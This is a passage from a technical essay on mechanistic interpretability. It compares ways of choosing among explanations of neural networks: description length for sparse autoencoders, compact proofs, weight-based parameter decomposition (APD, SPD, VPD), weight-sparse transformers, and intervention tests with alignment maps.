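Each explanation is simpler than the other in one of the two languages. Using the network's own vocabulary, meaning whatever a single neuron can compute, produces a tie in the XOR network, because P computes OR, Q computes AND and X computes BUT NOT, each with one neuron. Researchers can at least fix the vocabulary before they see the candidate explanations. Otherwise anyone could add a gate that does exactly what their favourite explanation describes, making that explanation one gate long. Fixing the vocabulary early does not show that it is the right one.

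### Equal sparsity in autoencoders

Méloux and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not single out one explanation, and this also applies to SAEs. Suppose a dictionary contains the features f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (−1, 1), ignoring the usual rule that each feature has length 1. The activity (1, 1) equals f₁ + f₂ and also 2f₁ + f₃. Both sums use two active features and have no error, so the standard criteria for SAEs rank them equally.

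If the labels of the three features are "past tense", "medicine" and "law", one version describes a medical text in the past tense and the other a legal text that is strongly past tense. Perfect labels would prevent this contradiction, because f₃ would be labeled "medicine without past tense" and the two versions would mean the same thing. Real labels are approximate, since a person or a language model writes them after looking at examples that activate the feature. The SAE's encoder, the part that turns activity into feature strengths, outputs only one version, but a different encoder for the same dictionary could output the other.

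Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed replacing sparsity with description length. They treat an SAE as a way of sending a network's activity to someone else. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activity from the dictionary. The cost per token (a word or piece of a word) is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

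where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. The term log₂ D is there because the sender has to specify which of the D features is meant, so a larger dictionary makes every active feature more expensive to name.

For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features, 25,000 dictionary entries and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active feature, which is as sparse as an explanation can be, but it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the ordinary SAE. The comparison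 somewhat favors the SAE, because the SAE loses about 7% of the variation in the activity and the other two schemes lose none.

These figures leave out the dictionary, which the receiver also needs. The GPT-2 SAE's dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The saving over raw activations would exceed that after roughly 34,000 tokens, so leaving the dictionary out is harmless here. But the dictionary of all possible texts is so large that it must be counted, and its size rules it out.

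Choosing by description length can also reverse a choice based on sparsity. SAEs with larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE could have one feature for each property, or three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is always sparser, here averaging 0.19 active features per input against 0.20. But if each feature is coded separately, it takes 0.95 bits per input and the two-feature version takes 0.94. If instead A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-feature version takes only 0.69 bits, while the two-feature version still takes 0.94. So description length favours a combined feature only when the combination is common enough.

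The simple formula gives f₁ + f₂ and 2f₁ + f₃ the same length, because L₀, B and D are the same for both. A finer code breaks the tie by giving shorter codewords to more common values. If f₁ has strength 1 four times as often as strength 2, the first version saves 2 bits. If f₃ is also active eight times as often as f₂, the second version saves about 3 bits and is shorter overall. Exact ties are therefore rare, and description length narrows the set almost to one. But the result depends on how often each feature occurs in the chosen texts, so a different collection of texts could reverse it without any change in the network.

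Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared the features. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. Sparser SAEs had features resembling whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Strokes are plausible parts of digits, but the SAEs were trained directly on the images, not on a network's activations, so the experiment couldn't show whether the shortest description matches what a network computes.

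### What the parsimony theorem assumes

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend description length from activations to whole explanations. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes, each performing a computation, joined by wires. The length of an explanation has two components. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of the boxes, and interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to connect those contents to concepts a person already has. Since anyone with the network can compute its behaviour exactly, they look for the shortest explanation within a set limit on error instead of adding length and error together. This removes the dependence on the number of inputs, but the researcher has to choose the limit.

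Gauderis and colleagues use the example of a classifier with 64 inputs that recognizes two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Describing the classifier as a single box takes 2,096 bits, and describing it as separate animal and colour pathways takes 1,744. They comment that the particular bit values they assign matter less than which description is shorter, but those values can determine which is shorter. The single-box diagram has three boxes and wires in total and the separated one has nine, so if each counted for 75 bits or more instead of 16, the single-box description would be shorter.

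Under their parsimony criterion, restructuring a model into a shorter representation improves the explanation exactly when it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. This follows directly from the definition of the total. A stronger result guarantees that every restructuring that shortens the representation meets the criterion if the code is comonotonic, meaning that a structure with a shorter code is never harder to interpret. Building such a code requires already knowing which structures are easier to interpret. The theorem therefore makes explicit an assumption that many interpretability methods rely on, but leaves open whether it is true.

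The theorem also compares upper bounds on description length. Two explanations with totals of 80 and 100 bits might have shortest possible statements of 60 and 50 bits, which would make the second one simpler. A restructured model also qualifies if it computes the same function as the original, within the error limit. For example, 2X + 2Y gives the same outputs as the four-neuron XOR network on all four inputs, but it is shorter and leaves out half of the network's neurons. So the shortest description of a function can describe a mechanism the network doesn't use, unless the error limit also applies to the network's internal parts.

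### Explanations that shorten proofs

Another approach judges an explanation by whether it helps to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers found that a transformer's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies the number it attends to most.

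They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy. The proof that uses no explanation runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation lets a proof treat many inputs as one case. For example, if attention depends only on the size of the numbers, their order doesn't matter. If small numbers get almost no attention, the proof can group them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
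|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate pathways and ignore order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs assume that every part of the network the explanation doesn't cover behaves as badly as it could, so a wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. This test is much stricter than ordinary faithfulness. If an explanation of the four-neuron XOR network covers only P and Q, a proof has to allow X and Y to take the values they have on any other input, and those values can raise the output above one half when the correct answer is "false". The proof can guarantee a correct output only for the two inputs whose answer is "true", so it certifies an accuracy of 50%. An explanation that covers only X and Y does no better. Both explanations are perfectly faithful by the ordinary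 measure, but only an account of all four neurons reaches 100%.

Gross and colleagues also found some evidence that accuracy matters separately from length. Several proofs treated the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true in all 151 transformers, but the approximation is closer in some than in others. Where it was closer, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the closeness of the approximation accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

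Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together. The two still trade off, as the table shows, and the method doesn't specify how many operations a percentage point of guaranteed accuracy is worth. Noise is a more serious obstacle. When the proofs approximated several matrices in a row, each with a small error, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate this way. If so, a correct explanation of a large network could still yield no useful proof. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

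### Are simple explanations more likely to be true?

One argument for preferring simple explanations makes no assumption about networks. There are about a thousand statements of 10 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits. If each wrong explanation has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a set of tests, about 0.001 wrong 10-bit explanations should pass on average, and about a million wrong 40-bit ones. A short explanation that passes is therefore much less likely to have passed by luck. This is a good reason to distrust complicated explanations found by searching through many possibilities, provided that the researcher chose the language for writing explanations beforehand.

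But the competing explanations in a candidate set often pass for reasons other than luck. They may describe one real pathway and omit another, as the circuit {A} does in the OR network. Choosing the explanation with the fewest statements doesn't prevent this, and the shorter of two such explanations is more likely to be the incomplete one.

The other argument is that training favours simplicity, so a simple explanation matches what training tends to produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that researchers widely believe networks are biased towards simple functions, but have characterized this bias precisely only in highly specific settings. It lists as an open question whether such a bias would produce the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers look for.

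The best evidence for a simplicity bias concerns which function a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the smallest two-part description, which adds the length of a solution to an error term that grows with the number of training examples. They tested this on images of digits, where a network could judge whether the digit was above or below five from its shape, from a watermark, or from its colour, a simple but unreliable clue. The theory predicts that a network with few examples will use colour, and that with more examples it will switch to shape once the better predictions outweigh the longer description. Where watermarks predict best, a network should memorize them only when it has enough examples to justify doing so. The trained networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an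 ideal compressor.

If this account is right, simplicity is a better guide to networks trained on little data than to networks trained on a lot. Marty and colleagues also note that the length of a solution depends on the primitives of the learning algorithm, which may be quite different from the gates or features researchers use to describe networks.

A larger problem with using this evidence to choose among mechanisms is that the explanations in a candidate set often agree about the entire function. When they do, a bias towards simple functions can't favour one over another. It would help to have evidence that, among mechanisms for the same function, training prefers those with few parts.

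Some training methods favor redundancy. Weight decay, which is commonly used, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If two neurons already carry the same signal, reading it from one of them with a weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while reading it from both with weights of 1 adds 2. The redundant arrangement is simpler by this measure, but a researcher who counts parts will prefer an explanation that omits half of it. The backup attention heads in language models and the non-overlapping groups of neurons that Yavuz found suggest that such redundancy is common. In networks like these, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts is more likely to identify one working pathway than the whole mechanism.

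## Should an explanation be readable from the weights?

Requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's weights is one way to keep it from leaving out parts of the mechanism. The weights are the network's complete program, and the activations are what that program produces on particular inputs. Two researchers who run the same network on different texts may find different features in its activations, but the weights they study are the same.

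The four-neuron XOR network, whose output is P − 2Q + X + Y, has twelve connections. The explanation that uses P and Q and the one that uses X and Y each mention only six of them. A reader can find the missing connections by comparing either explanation with the weights, without running an experiment.

Weight faithfulness, the formal version of this check, requires the parts into which a researcher divides a network to add up to its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the faithfulness of a circuit. Parts that add up to the weights must together reproduce the network's behaviour, but a network with different weights, such as 2X + 2Y in the XOR example, can behave the same way.

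Weight faithfulness alone rules out very little, because any set of parts can be made to sum to the network's weights by adding a remainder equal to the difference. Braun and colleagues imagine a collection of specialist networks, each handling one of the original network's tasks by a mechanism unrelated to the original's. With a remainder added, the collection sums exactly to the weights, and a single part is enough to reproduce the original's behaviour on any given input. Parameter decomposition methods, which divide weights into parts, therefore add further requirements.

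### Few parts per input, and simple ones

Braun and colleagues developed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. For example, removing a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue should change nothing on inputs about other subjects, even if the mechanism is spread over many neurons and layers. APD looks for simple parts that add up to the network's weights, with only a few parts needed for each input.

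A matrix counts as simpler when its rank is lower. A rank-one matrix measures how far the incoming activity points in one direction and writes the result along another. A rank-two matrix needs two such pairs of directions, and so on.

APD treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and trains parts P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length, to reduce three quantities. The first is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the parts. The second is how much the output changes when the network runs with only the *k* parts that matter most for a given input, as estimated from gradients. The third is a penalty that stands in for the total rank of the parts in use, because training by gradients cannot minimize rank directly.

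Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they could identify in advance. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions and then recovers them. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so they expected APD to find one rank-one part per column. The parts it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, but they were only about 89% of the correct length. In a version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%.

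A harder test uses a network with 50 neurons that approximates x + max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs, so it can't give every input its own neuron. APD found parts that each handled one input. Removing a random half of the parts made little difference if the parts for the active inputs were kept, and a large difference if they weren't. Some parts also carried fragments of a second input's computation. This was more common when Braun and colleagues split the neurons between two layers, although APD still found parts that crossed the layers. APD also needed extensive tuning, and it took a lot of computation because every part can be as large as the whole network.

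### Removing parts in any combination

The specialist networks described above fail a stricter test, which requires that the parts an input does not need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. In the XOR network on the input (1, 1), P adds 2 to the output and Q subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so a test that removes all the supposedly idle parts together would count P and Q as idle. Removing only one changes the output to −2 or 2, so the stricter test counts both as in use.

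The result also depends on how closely the output has to match. On (1, 0), P and X each contribute 1. If only the answer "true" matters, either neuron is enough, and a method designed to use few parts can keep P and treat X as idle, or the reverse, which brings back the two rival circuits. If the output has to stay at 2, both neurons are needed. Parameter decomposition methods compare the numerical outputs, or for language models the full set of predicted probabilities, which helps them detect redundant parts.

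APD only approximates the strict test. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a method (SPD) that trains on it more directly, by random sampling. SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small network to predict each piece's importance, *g*, between 0 and 1, on each input. It then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

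where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training penalizes changes to the output under these random removals, and also penalizes high importance values so that the method keeps as few pieces as it can.

SPD recovered the columns in both feature-squeezing networks with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost exactly the right lengths. It also handled two networks on which APD struggled or failed. One spreads its computation over three layers. The other is the feature-squeezing network with an identity matrix in the middle that passes activity on unchanged.

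The identity matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. In two dimensions, one piece can copy the horizontal part of the activity and another the vertical part. Two pieces that copy the diagonal directions also add up to the identity matrix, as do the pieces for any other pair of perpendicular directions. The network needs both pieces on almost every input, so none of the tests can distinguish one pair from another. Grouping the two pieces into one part of rank two removes the ambiguity.

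A more serious disagreement concerns the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs. APD divided the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into 100 parts, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 pieces in the same matrix that were nearly always used together, and so were effectively one part of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue that APD was wrong because its setting for *k* was poor, and they point out that SPD's parts match the network's weights more closely. They also say they had not known the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so the toy network could not by itself settle the conflict between two methods with the same three aims.

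### Decomposing a language model

Removing pieces at random can miss rare combinations whose removal does great damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most harmful way to remove the pieces the method rates as unimportant. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), trains on both random and adversarial removals.

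| Requirement | APD (January 2025) | SPD (June 2025) | VPD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight faithfulness | Penalty on the gap between the summed parts and the weights | Same | Same, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact |
| Few parts per input | Output must survive with only the *k* most important parts | Penalty on importance, with random removals | Same, plus adversarial removals |
| Simple parts | Penalty that approximates rank | Rank one by design | Rank one by design, plus a penalty on frequent use |

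VPD includes a remainder that makes any set of pieces sum to the weights, which shows again that weight faithfulness alone constrains an explanation very little. The requirement constrains the pieces in VPD because the method always treats the remainder as unimportant, so the network has to work without it. A further penalty keeps the remainder small.

VPD penalizes frequent use because rank alone doesn't always favor separate pieces over a merged one. Suppose one piece reads "French" and another reads "question", and both write along the same direction. Their sum also has rank one, because it reads a single combined direction. If the two features never occur together, the penalty without the frequency term is the same whether the pieces are merged or separate. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s × log₂(1 + s) for a piece that matters on *s* inputs. Two pieces that matter on 127 inputs each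 add a total penalty of 1,778, while a merged piece that matters on 254 adds about 2,031, so training now favors keeping them separate.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, about 10,000 of which were still in use after the decomposition was trained. On average, 205 pieces mattered for each word or word fragment. With all the pieces present and only the remainder of the weights missing, the model's prediction error was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces that VPD marked as important raised the error to 2.94, about the same as the original model's after 12% of its training compute, so the selected pieces omit a good deal.

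The pieces often had recognizable functions. Some in the attention layers responded to the verb "to be", to line breaks or to words such as "and" and "or", and many were spread over several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that was active when the model was completing an emoticon, changing its output so that the model predicted "o". The edit worked, which supports their interpretation of the piece. But they had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

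The adversarial test shows that the decomposition is still far from exact, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output drastically. When the adversary had 20 steps to find a harmful removal, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions). It rose to 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320.

Perfect robustness would probably be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 idle mechanisms each push an output up or down by 0.01 at random. Their pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3. An adversary that removes all the downward pushes leaves a total of about 5, even though the network was not really using any of these mechanisms. VPD's evaluation limits this by making the adversary choose removals that do harm across many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how robust a correct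 decomposition should be, and suggest asking which removals people will want to make in practice.

### How finely should the weights be split?

A decomposition also needs a scale. A mechanism for closing quotation marks might be one part, or it might be two parts that detect the quotation mark and copy its type. APD and VPD both treat this as a question of description length, here the number of bits needed to describe the parts that matter on an input. The cost is the sum, over those parts, of

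log₂ C + α × (rank of the part)

where C is the number of parts in the dictionary. As in the formula for SAEs, the logarithm pays for naming a part, while α sets the price of each unit of rank.

If α is zero, only names cost anything, and the cheapest decomposition has a single part, which is the whole network. If α is extremely large, every part has rank one. In between, suppose two rank-one parts are used equally often, and a fraction *c* of the inputs that need one also need the other. With a large dictionary, merging them shortens the description when

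α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ C) / 2

With 10,000 parts, an α of 1 merges two parts if they occur together more than about 13% of the time. An α of 7 raises the threshold to about 51%, and an α of 60 raises it to 90%. The two halves of the identity matrix always occur together, so any finite α merges them, which settles the ambiguity about their directions. For parts that occur together only some of the time, the researcher's choice of α determines whether they merge.

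The weights do not determine the value of α. In the derivation for APD, α is the number of bits used to record how strongly a part acts. In VPD, it reflects how much a researcher values short descriptions of single inputs relative to a compact dictionary for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully for the language model and mostly studied the ungrouped rank-one pieces, so their results do not show which value gives the most accurate account.

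Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the quantity they minimize is only a proxy. They want a short description of the computation, including what happens at each nonlinear step, but VPD shortens the description of the weights that the computation uses. Two sets of ten rank-one pieces take the same number of bits to describe, even if the pieces in one set act independently and those in the other combine in a complicated way inside the same neurons. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and no reason to think that rank and frequency of use are the best substitutes. Their diagrams of the model's behaviour show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them, so no one could compute the model's output from the diagrams alone.

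### What the requirement excludes and what it leaves open

Parameter decomposition excludes some explanations that match a network's outputs by the wrong means. A common alternative is the transcoder, a small separate network that learns to imitate one MLP block using a dictionary of features. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the language model's final predictions, giving each one clean activity from the original model. With 32 active features per layer, replacing all four MLP blocks raised the prediction error by only 0.18. When transcoders trained this way instead received activity that already contained the earlier transcoders' errors, they raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. Faithful copies of the blocks would have raised it much less. VPD raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, which is worse than the best transcoders in the setting they were trained for but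 far more consistent.

Parameter decomposition also limits needless splitting. Transcoders, like SAEs, tend to split features as their dictionaries grow. VPD's test discourages this because it may switch on several narrow copies of one mechanism at once, making the output too large. Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD from half to four times its usual number of available pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

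Runs can produce a stable number of pieces without producing the same pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different seeds, the best-matching pieces from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for the directions they wrote. For whole pieces, where both directions must match, the similarity was 0.28. Untrained pieces scored 0.01 on that measure, so the agreement is real but weak. Some of the difference could come from harmless choices of direction, as in the identity matrix. If so, grouping the pieces into larger parts should have raised the agreement substantially. It rose only to 0.32, but the grouping was not well tuned.

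Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. If so, weight faithfulness and the removal tests can rule out wrong explanations but cannot narrow the rest to one. The low agreement between runs might also come from imperfect training, which the adversarial results show is still a problem. Repeated runs alone cannot distinguish the two, because either would make the pieces differ from run to run.

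Parameter decomposition handles one kind of arbitrariness well. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that a reversible transformation can make a network's features unintelligible without changing what the network does. For example, someone could rotate the activity between two layers and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. Each rank-one piece of those weights would still have rank one, and removing it would have the same effect on the output as before. The network would therefore still divide into the same mechanisms, even though the list of directions would change.

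### Networks built so that their weights can be read

Srinivas recommends constraining networks during training so that their internal structure is less arbitrary. One way to do this is to limit the number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

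They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activity. When sparse models and dense ones, where most weights are not zero, had the same prediction error on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it has twelve nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly trace all of them without choosing a task first.

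The small circuits still involved some choices. For a task about nested lists, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate, treating several nodes as one. They considered this harmless but warned that merging nodes this way can hide separate computations. A sparse model's circuit may therefore not be the only one for its task, even when the weights are few enough to inspect.

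Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a role that can be described. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule that picks out those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.09, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. This rule would pass their 75% threshold, provided it applied to no more than half of the text.

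On new text, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Passing means only that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the sampled weights failed even in the sparse models, but their higher pass rates suggest that sparse training makes individual weights much more meaningful.

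Another approach is to replace ordinary neurons with bilinear ones. An ordinary neuron computes max(0, x), so the effect of its weights depends on whether the input makes x positive. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with no threshold. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite analyses of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues (2024) as recent examples of extracting circuits from weight matrices.

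XOR shows the appeal of bilinear layers. A single bilinear neuron can compute it as (a − b) × (a − b). Written with products, "OR but not AND" is (a² + b² − ab) − ab, and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" is (a² − ab) + (b² − ab). Both simplify to a² + b² − 2ab, as does the single neuron's formula. The two explanations that conflicted in the ordinary network are therefore different ways of writing one polynomial, which anyone can work out from the weights without running the network. The polynomial identifies what the layer computes, but not how the computation is divided among its neurons, because one neuron or several can produce the same polynomial. Stacking layers also produces many more terms, since two bilinear layers give products of four inputs and three give products of eight.

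### Does this carry over to ordinary networks?

Constraining a network during training changes which mechanism it learns, so a clear circuit in a sparse model is at best indirect evidence that an ordinary dense network has an equally readable mechanism. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to remain very inefficient and think they are unlikely to match the capabilities of the leading models. They also found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

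Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense networks share mechanisms. The sparse model's circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Longer lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is consistent with the dense models averaging too, though a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

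A more direct approach is to train a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues add "bridges", which translate activity between the two models at every layer, and train the sparse model so that a run can switch from one model to the other and still give the dense model's predictions. Their results are preliminary. Requiring the models to agree at many internal points is a stronger test than matching the final output, but the stand-in's weights still differ from the dense model's. It therefore does not meet the requirement of weight faithfulness, and a researcher would still need to show that the dense model computes its answers in the same way.

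## Can predicting untried interventions separate the candidates?

Researchers can use an explanation to predict the result of an untried intervention, whether they read the explanation from the weights or found it by experiment. Candidates that agree on every intervention used to find them may disagree about others, and the network's response then counts against at least one of them. Unlike a preference for small circuits, this evidence never rules out a correct description of the network.

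The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down each candidate in full, including its alignment map, and change nothing afterwards.
2. Find an intervention for which the candidates imply different results.
3. Record each prediction.
4. Run the intervention on the network.
5. Discard the candidates that predicted wrongly.

If the candidates aren't fixed in advance, a researcher can adjust an alignment map after every unexpected result. Suppose one candidate for the four-neuron XOR network is that only P and Q matter, and another is that only X and Y do. On the input (1, 1), a researcher gives X the value it has on (1, 0). The P and Q candidate implies that the answer stays "false", and the X and Y candidate implies that it becomes "true". The network's output is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which is "true" and rules out the P and Q candidate. Setting Q to zero on (1, 1) then makes the output 2, also "true",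 which rules out the X and Y candidate because it implies that Q is irrelevant. The researcher should therefore look for an account that includes all four neurons.

At best, each yes-or-no result would halve the candidate set, so 16 results could reduce 45,500 explanations to one. Real progress would be slower. Explanations of a large network are only approximate, so one wrong prediction is not enough to reject a candidate, and researchers have to compare average errors.

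### Alignment maps that fit anything

Predicting untried interventions can separate candidate explanations only if those explanations can fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that explanations in the algorithm-first approach cannot fail the usual tests if researchers place no limits on the alignment map.

An alignment map rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the algorithm. To swap the variable, a researcher applies the map, replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, and applies the map in reverse to get the activity from which the run continues. The map must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be simple. Sutter and colleagues showed that some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

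- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some activity leads to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task correctly.

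The four-neuron XOR network illustrates why the result holds. Take an algorithm that computes V = *a* AND *b* and then outputs "*a* OR *b*, but not V". Each of the four inputs produces a different activity, so a map can identify the input from the activity, put V in one coordinate and store the input in the others. For the input (0, 1), the coordinates are V = 0 and the stored input "01". Swapping in V from (1, 1) gives V = 1 with "01", a combination that no input produces. The algorithm now outputs "false", so the map's designer only has to pair this combination with an unused activity that gives a network output below one half, such as P = 0.1 and zero for the other neurons. The same construction works for any other choice of V. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activity into an output.

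The theorem shows that such maps exist, not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. They compared maps that assign variables to single neurons, linear maps that rotate the coordinates, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, the IIA of an algorithm that first checks each pair fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the results of the two checks in a simple form there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

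Flexible maps can also remove a difference in score between rival algorithms. Another task compared "(A and B) or (B and C)" with "B and (A or C)", where A, B and C each check whether two items are equal. Linear maps gave the second algorithm a higher IIA, particularly in later layers, but non-linear maps gave both almost perfect scores. Training did not always succeed. On the pairs task, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, probably because the non-linear map was too small.

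Sutter and colleagues found starker results for language models. They used the "John and Mary" task and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the two names. They tested openly available Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size when the models' weights were random.

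### Linear maps and unfamiliar names

Requiring the maps to be linear prevents them from acting as look-up tables. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer, for example, has 120 adjustable numbers and is the same for every input, so it cannot treat each input as a special case. This requirement favours the correct explanation only if networks store variables linearly.

The evidence that networks store variables linearly is mixed. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while the largest non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear storage but say they cannot formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Other researchers have found more complicated storage,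 such as days of the week arranged in a circle. If a variable takes a form that no linear map can isolate, allowing only linear maps excludes the right explanation.

A stricter test of prediction may achieve much of what the restriction does. In the main language-model experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with different names in the two sets. For the model with random weights, even the non-linear map now failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is consistent with the map for the random model having worked like a look-up table, which has no entry for an unfamiliar name.

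"Untried" has to mean more than "not in the training set". New sentences distinguished a trained model from a random one only when the names in them were also new. However, the experiment tested one algorithm on two networks, so it does not show that new names would separate two algorithms in the same trained network.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Some misleading matches survive even new names. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons:

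h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The neuron h₁ is causally disconnected, because nothing downstream uses it. The neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never varies on ordinary inputs. The signal travels through h₃. Suppose a researcher claims that the network stores *x* in the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, and tests this by replacing the activity along that direction in a run with x = 1 with the activity from a run with x = 5. The swap changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts. The swap got this result by using the variation in h₁, which normally has no effect, to activate h₂.

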